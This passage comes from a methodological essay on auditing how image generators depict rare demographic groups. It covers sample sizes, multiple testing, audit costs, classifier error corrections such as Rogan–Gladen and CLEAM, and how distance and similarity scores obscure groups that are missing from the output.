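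The problem gets worse when an auditor divides the images into many cells. In Wei and colleagues' data, most of the 24 cells held fewer than ten images on average. Suppose 17 cells hold six images each and the generator's true smiling rate is 50% in every cell. On average, about two cells will show a smiling rate of at least 83%, and about two will show a rate of at most 17%. An auditor who ranks the cells may publish these as the groups that the generator treats best and worst. There is also a 42% chance that at least one of the 17 cells will show a "significant" difference.

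The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 24 cells, the threshold falls to about 0.2%. If half the comparison group smiles, a cell needs at least ten images for even a unanimous result to be significant. Most of Wei and colleagues' cells have too few images to meet that requirement.

*KAISEN* illustrates the effect with real data. Its largest gaps came from combinations of attributes. The gap across combinations of race and type of insurance averaged 0.70, more than for any single attribute. These combinations had 8 to 14 cells, compared with two to five for a typical single attribute, and their smallest cells held only 30 to 45 patients. Some of the gaps may be real, but having more and smaller cells would have widened the gap between the highest and lowest rates anyway. The researchers had not planned significance tests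 for these combinations, so the largest gaps in the audit had the least evidence to support them.

Chance can reverse the direction of a measured bias. For *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023), Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues trained 200 text models to predict people's occupations from short biographies. They trained 50 at each of four sample sizes, keeping the proportion of women in each occupation the same across samples. At the smallest size, the test data contained only 41 people whom the model predicted to be surgeons. Most of the small-sample models recognised male surgeons more often than female ones, but some did the opposite. Part of this variation probably reflected real differences between the models, since each was trained on a different sample. But an auditor with only one of those samples couldn't have known which direction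 was typical.

Significant results from small groups also tend to exaggerate differences. If the true smiling rate among Black faces is 60%, against a baseline of 50%, an auditor with 38 Black faces gets a significant rise only when at least 26 of them (68%) smile. Any auditor who detects the ten-point difference with a sample of that size will therefore report it as at least 18 points.

### Sample sizes in earlier audits

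The table below lists the sample sizes that Mucher and colleagues give for earlier audits and for their own. It also shows how many images of a group each design would yield if the group's share were 2.4%, as it was for Black people in GPT Image's output.

| Images per prompt | Prompts | Images in all | Expected images of the group, per prompt | Expected images of the group, in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
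| 6 | 1,016 | 6,096 | 0.1 | 145 |
| 10 | 105 | 1,050 | 0.2 | 25 |
| 20 | 18 | 360 | 0.5 | 9 |
| 30 | 146 | 4,380 | 0.7 | 104 |
| 50 | 93 | 4,650 | 1.2 | 110 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 2.4 | 24 |
| 100 (Mucher and colleagues) | 150 | 15,000 | 2.4 | 356 |
| 300 | 8 | 2,400 | 7 | 57 |
| 300 | 14 | 4,200 | 7 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 400,000 | 238 | 9,500 |

Only the audit with 10,000 images per prompt would reach 194 images of the group for a single prompt. If each audit combined all its prompts, only the design by Mucher and colleagues would also reach that number. In practice, their 15,000 images from Imagen 4 Fast included only 172 Black people, even though they had chosen many of the surnames, places and occupations in their prompts for their large Black populations.

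The comparison is unfair to some of these audits. Several measured each group's share of the images, which requires fewer images, and some named the group in the prompt, so they had enough images of it. The calculation shows what samples of these sizes could reveal about how a generator depicts a rare group under neutral prompts.

Using many prompts with a few images each can work well for estimating an average over prompts, but it gives little information about any one prompt. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, stereotyping scores from one seed had a correlation of only 0.62 with scores for the same prompts from another seed. Averaging three seeds raised the reliability of the score to 0.83, and the paper recommends using at least three.

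Recent audits are generally no larger. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025), which examines how generated objects change when the prompt mentions a demographic group, used 20 images for each combination of generator, object and prompt. If half of 20 images have some feature, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 70%. *Beyond Categories of Caste* (2026) used 1,536 images and describes 1,200 to 1,500 as usual for earlier work. An audit of 1,500 images made with neutral prompts would contain about 36 people from a group with a 2.4% share and about six from a group with a 0.375% share.

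### Large differences in small samples

Fewer than 194 images are enough to notice that a generator gives nearly every old woman a miserable expression. The power formula gives how large a difference has to be for a small audit to detect it. The next table again assumes that half of the comparison group has the feature.

| True rate in the rare group | Images of the group needed | Neutral images at a 2.4% share | Neutral images at a 0.375% share |
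|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 33,000 | 209,000 |
| 60% | 194 | 8,200 | 51,700 |
| 70% | 47 | 2,000 | 12,500 |
| 80% | 20 | 840 | 5,300 |
| 90% | 10 | 420 | 2,700 |

The formula slightly underestimates the smallest counts, and an exact calculation for the last row gives 12 images instead of 10. Balestri's sample had 38 Black faces, enough to reliably detect a true rate of about 73% or more, and six Asian faces, enough only if the true rate was at least 96%.

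*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how extreme the observed rate must be to count as significant for each group size, and finds that a group with only a few members may never give conclusive evidence. For example, if half of the comparison group smiles, no result from five images can be significant at the usual 5% level, because there is a 6.25% chance that either all five or none would smile.

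An auditor needs fewer images when a feature is rare in the comparison group. About 50 to 70 are enough to detect a rise from 5% to 15%. Small samples are therefore more useful for detecting crude stereotypes, such as showing people from one country in rags, than for comparing common features such as smiling, formal clothes or an outdoor setting. Generators may differ on these common features by ten or fifteen percentage points without any single picture looking odd.

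Even a very small sample can contain evidence of a difference. In the invented audit of 1,000 images, three of the four old people looked sad, compared with about 10% of everyone else. If old people's true rate were also 10%, three or more out of four would look sad only 0.4% of the time. The difference is therefore significant, but its size is almost unknown, because the interval for old people's true rate runs from 30% to 95%. If even one of the three sad faces is not actually sad, the probability of a result at least that extreme rises to 5.2%, and the difference is no longer significant.

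### Generating more images

An auditor can often solve the problem by generating more images, which costs less than the size of published audits might suggest. OpenAI's *GPT Image 1.5* page lists prices of $0.009, $0.034 and $0.133 for a square image at low, medium and high quality. It also lists limits of 5 to 250 images a minute, depending on how much the customer has spent. For the newer GPT-Image-2.6, OpenAI's *Image generation* guide lists a price of $30 per million output tokens, the units the company bills images in. At that price, the guide's sample estimate of 823 tokens comes to about $0.025 an image.

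Someone also has to label the pictures. Wei and colleagues asked 19 volunteers to judge the race of 300 faces each. This took them 15 minutes on average, a rate of about 1,200 faces an hour per person.

| | 8,200 images (2.4% share) | 51,700 images (0.375% share) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5, low quality | $74 | $465 |
| GPT Image 1.5, medium quality | $279 | $1,758 |
| GPT Image 1.5, high quality | $1,091 | $6,876 |
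| GPT-Image-2.6, sample estimate | $202 | $1,276 |
| Generation time at 5 images a minute | 27 hours | 7 days |
| Generation time at 250 images a minute | 33 minutes | 3.4 hours |
| Labelling time for one person | 7 hours | 43 hours |

At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, labelling would add about $140 or $860 for each person who judges the full set. A careful study would cost more, because Wei and colleagues' volunteers gave only a first impression of race, and nobody could keep up their pace for 43 hours without tiring. An auditor could save much of the labelling cost by using software to find likely members of the rare group and paying people to examine only those, but the audit would not count any members the software missed.

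For a group with a 2.4% share, a few hundred dollars will usually buy enough images to detect a ten-point difference on one generator. Even this can be too much for researchers without funding. *Beyond Categories of Caste* left out DALL·E because it cost $0.08 an image, although at that price its 1,536 images would have cost only about $123. Mucher and colleagues also chose faster and cheaper versions of their generators over better ones, so their budget affected which products they tested as well as how many images they made.

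Testing eight generators in two languages multiplies the number of images and the cost by 16, and studying combinations of attributes requires enough images to cover the rarest combination. If a group has not appeared at all, the auditor can calculate only the minimum number of images needed. Gemini produced no Black faces in 1,600 images, so their share is probably below 0.19%, and at a share below that limit, collecting 194 of them would take at least 100,000 images. At $0.039 per image, the price reported in *Beyond Categories of Caste* for the same generator, this would cost at least $4,000. If the true share were a tenth of that limit, it would cost at least $40,000, and if Gemini never produces a Black face for these prompts, no number of images would be enough.

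A company may also withdraw the generator before the auditor can extend the sample. OpenAI shut down GPT Image 1, the predecessor of the version Balestri tested, on 23 October 2026. Companies offer dated versions of some models, which let an auditor return to the same one for a while. But an auditor can't simply add a successor's images to the old sample, because the successor may differ in whom it shows and how it shows them.

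## When the label is wrong: classifier errors in rare groups

An auditor who generates 50,000 images to find a few hundred members of a rare group will usually use an attribute classifier to identify them. The sample sizes calculated so far assume that every label is right. But when a group is rare, even an accurate classifier can mislabel enough other people as members to make up much of the group's sample.

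### How a 1% error swamps a 1% group

Suppose a group makes up 1% of a generator's output, and a classifier recognises 90% of its members but also gives the group's label to 1% of everyone else. Among 10,000 images, 100 show members, and the classifier labels 90 of them correctly. It also labels 99 of the other 9,900 images as members. So 189 images carry the label, and only 90 of those labels (48%) are correct.

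In general, the proportion of correct labels is

sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π)),

where π is the group's true share, s is the proportion of members that the classifier recognises, and f is the proportion of non-members that it mislabels as members. When π is small, nearly all the images are of non-members, so even a tiny f produces many false labels.

The false labels also distort depiction. Say 70% of the group's members look sad, compared with 50% of everyone else. If the 99 mislabelled people look like the majority, the rate of sad faces among the 189 is

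0.476 × 70% + 0.524 × 50% = 59.5%.

A real difference of 20 points appears as 9.5. The next table keeps the same error rates and varies the group's share.

| True share | Share as labelled | Labels that are correct | Apparent size of a 20-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9% | 91% | 18.0 points |
| 2.4% | 3.1% | 69% | 13.7 points |
| 1% | 1.9% | 48% | 9.5 points |
| 0.375% | 1.3% | 25% | 5.1 points |
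| 0.1% | 1.1% | 8% | 1.7 points |

A smaller apparent difference also takes more images to detect. With perfect labels, an auditor would need about 47 members, or 4,700 neutral images at a 1% share. With these errors, the auditor needs about 214 labelled faces, or 11,300 neutral images. Even with more images, the estimate will still settle at 9.5 points.

Dilution is the milder problem, because it only hides a difference. Classifiers don't mislabel people at random, so their mistakes can also create a false difference. A frown deepens the lines in a face, so a classifier might take frowning forty-year-olds for old people. Suppose half of the old people and half of everyone else look sad, but 80% of the 99 people mislabelled as old do. Then 66% of the people labelled "old" will look sad, and the auditor will report a 16-point bias that comes entirely from the classifier.

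### Correcting the share

If the auditor knows the classifier's error rates, simple algebra can remove their average effect on a group's share. Write c for the proportion of non-members that the classifier labels correctly, so that c = 1 − f. The labelled share a has two sources, members whom the classifier recognises and non-members whom it mislabels:

a = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π).

Solving for the true share gives

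π = (a + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It can be applied to Balestri's 1,600 GPT Image pictures, in which DeepFace labelled 38 faces as Black, an apparent share of 2.375%. The table assumes that DeepFace recognised 90% of the Black faces.

| Non-members labelled correctly | Corrected share | Implied number of Black faces |
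|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.6% | 42 |
| 99.5% | 2.1% | 34 |
| 99% | 1.5% | 25 |
| 98% | 0.4% | 7 |
| 97.5% | −0.1% | −2 |

The last row gives an impossible negative share because an error rate of 2.5% would on average produce 40 false labels, more than the 38 labels DeepFace gave in total. The recognition rate matters much less. With c at 99%, raising it from 80% to 100% lowers the corrected share only from 1.7% to 1.4%.

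The result therefore depends on knowing c to a fraction of a percentage point, which requires a large validation sample. An auditor who checks 500 non-members and finds five errors will estimate c at 99%, with a 95% confidence interval from 97.7% to 99.6%. Over that interval, the corrected share ranges from 0.1% to 2.2%, not including sampling error in the 38 faces.

A group's apparent share puts a rough ceiling on c, the false-label rate, because false labels can't outnumber all labels. DeepFace found no Black faces in 1,600 Gemini images, so it probably mislabels fewer than 0.19% of the people in those images as Black. If the same limit applied to GPT Image's pictures, at least 35 of the 38 Black labels would probably be right. But Gemini drew mostly women and GPT Image mostly men, and by Balestri's skin measurements the darkest faces were all Gemini's. DeepFace may have mislabelled some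 people in GPT Image's pictures as Black and missed some Black people in Gemini's. A person could check the GPT Image labels by looking at the 38 pictures.

The correction estimates how many of the labels are right but not which ones, so it does little to improve measurements of how the group is depicted. An auditor who assumes that mislabelled people look like the majority can subtract their contribution, which in the first example brings the estimate from 59.5% back to 70%. But this roughly doubles the margin of error. With 189 labelled faces, the estimate would be 70% plus or minus about 15 points, even if the auditor knew both error rates exactly.

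### CLEAM

*On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) applies this correction to image generators under the name CLEAM, short for Classifier Error-Aware Measurement. Its error model covers an attribute with two values, such as female and male. Each image then shows a woman labelled female, a woman labelled male, a man labelled male or a man labelled female. The probability of each case is the true share of that sex multiplied by the classifier's accuracy or error rate for that sex. Adding the probabilities of the two cases labelled "female" gives the equation for a above.

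The method has four steps.

1. Measure the classifier's accuracy for each sex on labelled photographs that it did not train on.
2. Run the classifier on 30 batches of 400 generated images and record the apparent share in each.
3. Average the 30 shares and apply the formula, which is the same as Rogan and Gladen's.
4. Calculate a 95% confidence interval for the average from the variation between batches, and put both ends through the formula.

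The interval treats the accuracies from step 1 as exact, so it leaves out the uncertainty that dominated the example of the 38 faces.

To test the method, Teo and colleagues needed generated images with trustworthy labels. They took about 9,000 faces from each of two older face generators, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. Four online workers labelled each image, and the majority decided. By this count, 64.2% of StyleGAN2's faces were women. One classifier recognised 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men and put the figure at 61.0%. CLEAM corrected it to

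(0.610 − 0.017) / (0.947 − 0.017) = 63.8%.

A weaker classifier gave an estimate of 53.2%, which CLEAM raised to 63.6%. Across the two face generators, CLEAM reduced the average error from 8–10% of the true value to about 1%. For Stable Diffusion's pictures of "an individual", the true share of women was 18.6%, the raw estimate was 20.3% and the corrected estimate was 18.7%. Applying the formula to the published accuracies gives 18.3% instead, which is still much closer to the true share than the raw estimate.

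Classifier error can be larger than the improvements reported in published research. Teo and colleagues cite a method for making image generators fairer that had a reported improvement of 2.35%. When they tested the type of classifier used to measure that improvement, it was off by 4.98%.

CLEAM's tests provide little evidence about rare groups. The smallest share in any of them was 10%, and CLEAM's statistical model assumes that no share is close to zero. The way errors are scored also understates CLEAM's error for small groups. In one test, Teo and colleagues built a set of real photographs in which 90% of the people were young. The classifier estimated this share at 69.0% and CLEAM estimated it at 90.5%, a relative error of only 0.56%. For the 10% who were not young, the classifier's estimate was 31% and CLEAM's was 9.5%, which is 5% too low. If a group's true share were 1%, the same error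 of half a percentage point would make the estimate wrong by 50%.

Step 1 is even riskier for small groups, because the classifier's accuracy rates come from real photographs. Teo and colleagues compared these rates with those for generated images and found them close enough for their purpose. One classifier labelled 98.3% of men correctly in photographs and 96.6% in StyleSwin's images, a difference that hardly matters when women make up two-thirds of the output. But if a group with a true share of 1% had the same error rates, its measured share would be about 4.3%, and CLEAM would lower this only to 2.8%, nearly three times the true share.

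Teo and colleagues outline an extension to attributes with more than two values but do not test it. Instead of a single equation, the auditor solves a set of simultaneous equations, one for each label. This requires measuring how often the classifier mistakes each group for every other group. Three groups require six such error rates, and the 24 cells that Wei and colleagues used require 552.

In several recent audits, researchers improved or checked the classifier, then counted its labels without correcting for errors. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a more accurate model for *BiasIG*, a benchmark of eight generators. Wei and colleagues validated FairFace on generated faces and concluded that its errors could not explain their main results. Mucher and colleagues compared an AI model's labels with their own.

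### How well classifiers do on generated faces

Luo and colleagues tested six classifiers on 1,000 generated images, chosen to cover all the races, sexes and age groups in their study. Ten trained annotators supplied the reference labels. The table gives the percentage of images that each classifier labelled correctly.

| Model | Sex | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2 | 71.4 | 37.9 |
| BLIP-2 | 97.4 | 77.1 | 69.6 |
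| MiniCPM-V-2 | 98.2 | 88.5 | 32.4 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.5 | 100.0 | 78.9 | 61.5 |
| InternVL | 100.0 | 74.3 | 82.1 |
| InternVL after further training | 100.0 | 98.6 | 95.2 |

The further training used the labelled photographs that FairFace was trained on. CLIP's result for age is barely better than guessing, since there were only three age groups. The best model scored 98.6% for race, but the test used only four categories (white, Black, East Asian and South Asian) and left out Latino and Middle Eastern people, who are harder to classify.

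Wei and colleagues instead checked FairFace's labels against the words of the prompt. They used prompts such as "a photorealistic portrait of a young Asian female" to make 100 images of each combination of gender, race and age with each of their eight generators. The gender labels almost always matched the prompt, and FairFace almost never confused Asian and white faces. Most age errors were between neighbouring groups, and FairFace did comparatively well on people over 60.

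Using the prompt as the correct label is convenient, but it can bias the measured error rate in either direction. If a generator prompted for "old" produces someone who looks 50, and FairFace estimates the age as 50, the test counts the generator's error as FairFace's. Underestimating FairFace's errors is probably the more serious problem. A generator prompted for an old woman may produce white hair and deep wrinkles, which any classifier would recognise. The old women who appear when the prompt is just "a person" may look less obviously old, so FairFace could do worse on the faces that an audit with neutral prompts has to find.

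A high correlation between automated and human counts can also be misleading. Yamani and Baslyman (2024) compared human and automated versions of an audit of Stable Diffusion, and concluded from high correlations that software could replace people in three of the audit's four parts. But correlation is insensitive to constant errors. If a classifier added one percentage point to the share of every rare group, its results would still correlate almost perfectly with human counts, even though it would report a share of 0.5% as 1.5%.

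### Why accuracy on a balanced test does not carry over

In a balanced test with four racial groups, each group appears in a quarter of the images. In a generator's output, 96% of the images may show white people. A classifier that does well on the test can do badly on the generator's output.

The best model in Luo and colleagues' test got race wrong in 1.4% of images. If its errors were spread evenly over the three wrong labels, about 0.47% of faces outside a given group would receive that group's label. In the balanced test, 98.6% of the faces with that label would be labelled correctly. The figure would fall to 68% for a group that made up 1% of the images, and to 44% for one that made up 0.375%. With CLIP's accuracy, only 7% of the labels would be correct for a group that made up 1%.

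Real errors are not spread evenly across groups, which can make an audit more or less accurate. In a mostly white output, a rare group's count depends heavily on how often the classifier gives white faces that group's label, and overall accuracy doesn't reveal this rate. The rate may be very low for the Black label, as the zero in Gemini's output suggests, but high for the Latino and Middle Eastern labels. DeepFace labelled 23 of Gemini's 1,600 faces as Middle Eastern, and mislabelling 1.5% of the white faces would account for all 23.

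The same reasoning applies to age. Wei and colleagues note that errors between neighbouring age groups tend to average out. That works when the groups are about the same size, because roughly as many people are mislabelled as older as are mislabelled as younger. But in their neutral images, about 600 people were labelled 40 to 59 and only 41 were labelled 60 or over. If FairFace mislabelled 3% of 600 middle-aged people as 60 or over, it would wrongly add 18 people to the older group. To balance those errors, it would have to mislabel almost half of the people who really were 60 or over as younger.

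An auditor needs separate error rates for each group, measured on images from the generator being audited. Overall accuracy on the skewed output is not enough, because a program that labelled every face white would agree with DeepFace on 96.4% of Balestri's images without recognising anyone else. How often the classifier labels a group's members correctly has to be measured on a set with enough members in it. How often it wrongly gives other people that group's label has to be measured on a large sample of the people the generator normally draws.

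### When people disagree about the label

All of these calculations compare the classifier's label with a correct one, but for some groups human viewers don't agree on the correct label. In Wei and colleagues' study, 19 raters identified white, Black and Asian faces with accuracies between 89% and 97%, but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another. Faces from these last three groups also overlapped in FairFace's internal representation, which suggests that better software would not fully separate them.

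Mucher and colleagues had similar trouble with the Hispanic category. Their two human labellers and the AI model agreed fairly well overall, but their kappa for that category was only 0.463. The disagreements over it were mostly about whether the person was Hispanic or white (59%) or Hispanic or Asian (33%). The AI model tended to apply the Hispanic label to people the humans considered white. If most of the images show white people, even a slight tendency of this kind could account for much of the apparent Hispanic share.

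Wei and colleagues dealt with this by merging the groups that people confuse. Mucher and colleagues kept the Hispanic category but warned that its results were unreliable. Luo and colleagues left the category out, arguing that Latino people vary so much in appearance that a classifier could identify them only by relying on stereotypes.

Classifier errors can also distort an audit's findings about how a group is depicted. Suppose a classifier recognises Latino people only when they have dark hair and tanned skin. Every face in the "Latino" group will have those features, and the auditor will conclude that the generator depicts Latino people in one stereotyped way. The generator may also have produced Latino faces without those features, which the classifier labelled as white. Missing some members of a group doesn't bias an estimate of how the group is depicted if the missing members are typical,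 but this classifier misses the people who don't fit the stereotype.

A generated person has no true race or age, but an audit is mostly about what viewers will see, so the auditor can define the correct label as the one a stated population of viewers would give. The auditor can then measure how much viewers disagree. If 12 of 20 viewers see a woman as Latina, the auditor can count her as 0.6 when calculating the share of Latinas and give her the same weight when estimating how Latinas are depicted.

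The definition makes the result depend on who the viewers are. Luo and colleagues' ten annotators included three Chinese people and one Latino person. Viewers in Mexico City might divide the same faces differently. The definition also requires keeping ambiguous images. Teo and colleagues discarded about 3% of the faces from the two older generators because the workers could not identify them. That is harmless when measuring whether women make up 61% or 64% of the output, but many rare groups each make up less than 3%.

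### Scores for how a group looks

An audit of how groups are depicted needs a label for the feature being compared as well as for the group, and the feature label can be wrong more often for one group than for another. Suppose 10% of young people and 10% of old people look sad, and software recognises 90% of the sad faces in both groups. If it also labels 5% of the young faces that don't look sad as sad, and 15% of the old ones, the measured rates will be 13.5% for young people and 22.5% for old people. This nine-point difference would appear even if every age label were correct.

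Many auditors use general-purpose scores for features that are harder to define than sadness, such as quality or faithfulness to the prompt. Researchers validate such a score by collecting human ratings of many images and checking that the score ranks them similarly. *Position*, a paper by Johnson, Hamna and colleagues that Microsoft Research posted in July 2025, argues that hardly anyone has done this for concepts that generators rarely depict. It draws on two case studies with marginalised communities to identify two reasons why the usual procedure fails.

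The first is that rating the images requires community knowledge. Most online workers can't tell whether a picture shows a braille display that a blind person could use. The people qualified to judge are few and have limited time, so it is hard to collect as many ratings as validation normally requires.

Johnson and colleagues call the second obstacle "shades of bad". To show that a score ranks good images above bad ones, researchers need some of each. If a generator gets a rare concept wrong every time, all the ratings are low, and they provide almost no ranking to test the score against. A high average correlation on common subjects is therefore little evidence that the score works for a rare group.

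*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) tested several scores with three disability communities. The researchers used three generators they knew to differ so that the images would vary in quality. A designated leader from each community rated the images from 1 to 5 for how well they represented the community. The researchers also trained a separate scorer for each community on its leader's earlier ratings. The table shows how closely three of the scores matched the leaders' ordering of 90 to 120 new images per community. The measure is Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation.

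| Score | Blind and partially sighted people, Kenya | People of short stature, Kenya | People of short stature, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| LLaVAScore | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Scorer trained for the community | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

CLIPScore, a common measure of how well an image fits its prompt, barely predicted the leaders' opinions, and none of its three results clearly differs from zero. LLaVAScore, which uses a vision-language model to rate the fit, did better. The trained scorers did best in all three communities, though their lead over LLaVAScore was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

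Some of the low agreement comes from the ratings rather than the scores. Each community's ratings came from one person, and when the leader for blind and partially sighted people rated images a second time, agreement with the first ratings was only 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which limits how closely any score could match them. The researchers also removed images of deformed bodies before the leaders saw them, to spare them distress, so even the trained scorers have not been tested on some of the generators' worst failures.

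## How summary scores and merged categories hide rare groups

An auditor can miss a rare group when turning labels into results, even if every label is correct. Most audits condense thousands of labels into a few scores, and many merge or omit categories that contain few images. The scores can be very precise yet contain almost no information about the group. For example, Wei and colleagues report bootstrap intervals narrower than 0.03 around almost all of their distance scores, although their 8,000 neutral images included only eight old women.

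### A stable average over 47,040 prompts

Luo and colleagues built the BiasIG benchmark's 47,040 prompts from 179 occupations, 12 pairs of opposite characteristics such as rich and poor, and 11 sets of social relations. Some prompts leave sex, race and age open ("a nurse"), and others specify them ("a male nurse"). When a prompt specifies a group, the score is the percentage of images that match the request. When it doesn't, the researchers compare the group shares in the images with American labour statistics for occupations, or with world population figures for other prompts.

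They make this comparison with cosine similarity, which treats two lists of shares as arrows and measures how closely the arrows point in the same direction. If p is the list of generated shares and q is the reference, then

score = ½ × [p · q / (‖p‖ ‖q‖) + 1].

Here p · q is the sum of the products of matching shares, and ‖p‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared shares in p. A perfect match scores 100%. The eight generators' average scores across attributes and prompts ranged from 82.4% (PixArt-Σ) to 89.3% (SDXL).

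Luo and colleagues generated eight images per prompt but report that a single image per prompt gives nearly the same scores. They put the difference at "0.97% variance", without defining the measure. An average over this many prompts would be stable in any case. If scores for individual prompts had a standard deviation of 20 points, the average over 10,000 prompts would have a standard error of only 0.2 points. Scores for individual prompts are less stable, as the differences between seeds in *IMPLICIT-Bench* showed.

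The results for "an attractive person" show what the average leaves out. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/320, which suggests 40 versions of the prompt with eight images each. *BIGbench* (2024), an earlier benchmark with the same number of prompts, creates such versions by adding descriptive details to a basic phrase. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, 99.06% of the attractive people were 30 or younger, so three of the 320 were older. The four other generators in that table produced no one over 30. With only one image per version, Stable Diffusion 1.5 would produce 40 images, and there would be about a two-in-three chance that none showed anyone over 30. In that case, the share of young people would rise by less than one percentage point, but the auditor would have no pictures of older attractive people.

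The score also changes little when a small group disappears completely. Suppose the reference is 50% young, 36% middle-aged and 14% old, and a generator never shows old people but keeps the other two groups in the right ratio. Its score for age is 98.8%. If sex and race match the reference and all three attributes count equally, its overall score is 99.6%. Excluding a larger group lowers the score more, but a generator that shows only men still scores 85.4% for sex against an even reference.

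Luo and colleagues also calculate a manifestation factor to separate two kinds of bias. They call it ignorance when a generator shows too many white people for both "rich" and "poor", and discrimination when it shows too many for one and too few for the other. The factor starts at 0.5, rises with discrimination and falls with ignorance. The size of each change depends on the squared differences from the reference. If a 1% group is missing from both sets of images, the change before weighting is 0.01² + 0.01² = 0.0002. A 20-point surplus of a large group in both sets gives 0.08, 400 times as much. All eight generators had factors between 0.63 and 0.66, on the discrimination side, but the absence of rare groups could hardly have changed that result.

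### What happens to a distance score when a group disappears

Total variation distance has the same weakness. If a group makes up 1% of the reference and the generator never shows it, the shares go from 99% and 1% to 100% and 0%. The distance is

½ × (|1 − 0.99| + |0 − 0.01|) = 0.01.

Moving two percentage points from one large group to another gives a distance of 0.02, so this small imbalance scores twice as badly as leaving out a rare group entirely.

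Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence has the opposite problem. It adds up, over all groups g,

P_ref(g) × log[P_ref(g) / P_gen(g)],

where P_ref is the group's share in the reference and P_gen is its share in the generated images. If the generator never shows the group, the formula divides by zero and the score is infinite. Auditors usually avoid this by replacing the zero with a small constant. The next table gives the score for the missing 1% group, using natural logarithms.

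| Constant used instead of zero | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.014 |
| 0.000001 | 0.082 |
| 0.0000000001 | 0.174 |

The images are the same in every row, but the score is 12 times as high in the last row as in the first. The order of the two distributions also matters. If the auditor swaps them, the missing group adds nothing to the sum, and the score is 0.010 without any constant.

Wei and colleagues' comparison of emotion prompts with the neutral prompt shows both effects. They weight each cell by its share under the emotion prompt, so a cell that empties under that prompt drops out of the sum. A cell that is empty only under the neutral prompt makes the score infinite. With 1,000 neutral images, the smallest share above zero is 0.001, so without a constant no finite score can exceed log₂(1,000), or 9.97. Three of their 48 scores are higher: 10.20 and 15.57 for SANA under anger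 and disgust, and 12.77 for Hunyuan under anger. The size of these three therefore depends on the constant. SANA's neutral images included no one over 40, so any older face under "disgusted" falls into a cell that was empty.

The researchers warn that near-empty cells can inflate KL divergence, and they prefer Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and always lies between 0 and 1. SANA ranks only fourth of the eight generators under disgust when measured by JS divergence. But JS divergence again understates the loss of a small group. Erasing a 1% group gives a score of 0.005, and Wei and colleagues treat a shift as practically significant only above 0.05. If the other groups kept their proportions, a group that made up 9% of the neutral images could vanish under an emotion prompt without reaching that threshold.

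### Why small samples inflate distance scores

A distance score can also report bias where none exists. Suppose a generator shows four groups exactly equally often. In 20 images, the counts will rarely be five each, and every departure adds to the distance, whichever group is ahead. The errors can't cancel because the formula uses absolute differences. For K equally common groups and n images, the average total variation distance from sampling alone is approximately

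√[(K − 1) / (2πn)].

The table shows the average score of a perfectly even generator.

| Number of groups | 20 images | 100 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 24 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

An auditor who compared these scores directly would conclude that the generator was more biased on combinations of attributes than on gender. The error matters less when the true distance is large. Wei and colleagues found distances of at least 0.23 for race with 1,000 images per generator, far more than sampling could produce.

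The same effect makes BiasIG's stability hard to interpret. Suppose each image a generator makes is equally likely to show a man or a woman, independently of the other images, and the reference is also even. If each prompt were scored separately, the average score would be 97.5% with eight images per prompt and 85.4% with one, because a single image shows only one sex. Luo and colleagues found almost no such change. Perhaps each prompt nearly always produced the same kind of person, or the researchers combined images from many prompts before scoring them.

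Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied this problem for scores that summarise how much a model's performance differs between groups. They examined six, including the gap between the best and worst group, the average deviation and the variance, and all six were too high on average. For the variance they derived the exact error:

average measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error.

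The formula also applies to a feature such as smiling. If ten groups each have 20 images and a true smiling rate of 50%, each squared standard error is 0.25/20 = 0.0125. The measured variance between groups will average 0.0125 although the true variance is zero, so the groups will typically appear to differ from their average by about 11 percentage points.

Lum and colleagues' corrected estimator subtracts the average squared standard error, which the auditor estimates from the data, and replaces negative results with zero. This works less well for very small groups because they estimate each group's squared standard error as Y(1 − Y)/n, where Y is the observed rate and n is the number of images. A group with one image has a rate of either 0 or 1, so its estimated squared standard error is zero and the correction subtracts nothing for it, even though its rate is the most uncertain. Dividing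 by n − 1 instead of n corrects the underestimate for groups of two or more images, but still gives no estimate for a group with one image.

Lum and colleagues also found that the usual bootstrap makes the problem worse. The original sample differs from the truth by chance, and each resample differs from the original by chance, so sampling noise enters roughly twice. A "double-corrected" estimator subtracts both amounts. In simulations, they divided 5,000 people among 100 groups and counted how often a 95% bootstrap interval contained the true variance.

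| Simulated groups | No correction | One correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same true rate, same size | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Same true rate, different sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Different true rates, same size | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Different true rates, different sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the groups did not differ, the uncorrected intervals never included the true value. The researchers then tested a model that predicts high incomes from American census records. Before correction, its ability to recognise high earners seemed to vary significantly by race and by age, but neither result was significant after the double correction. Some analysts avoid the inflated scores by removing small groups, but Lum and colleagues warn that this may further marginalise the people in them.

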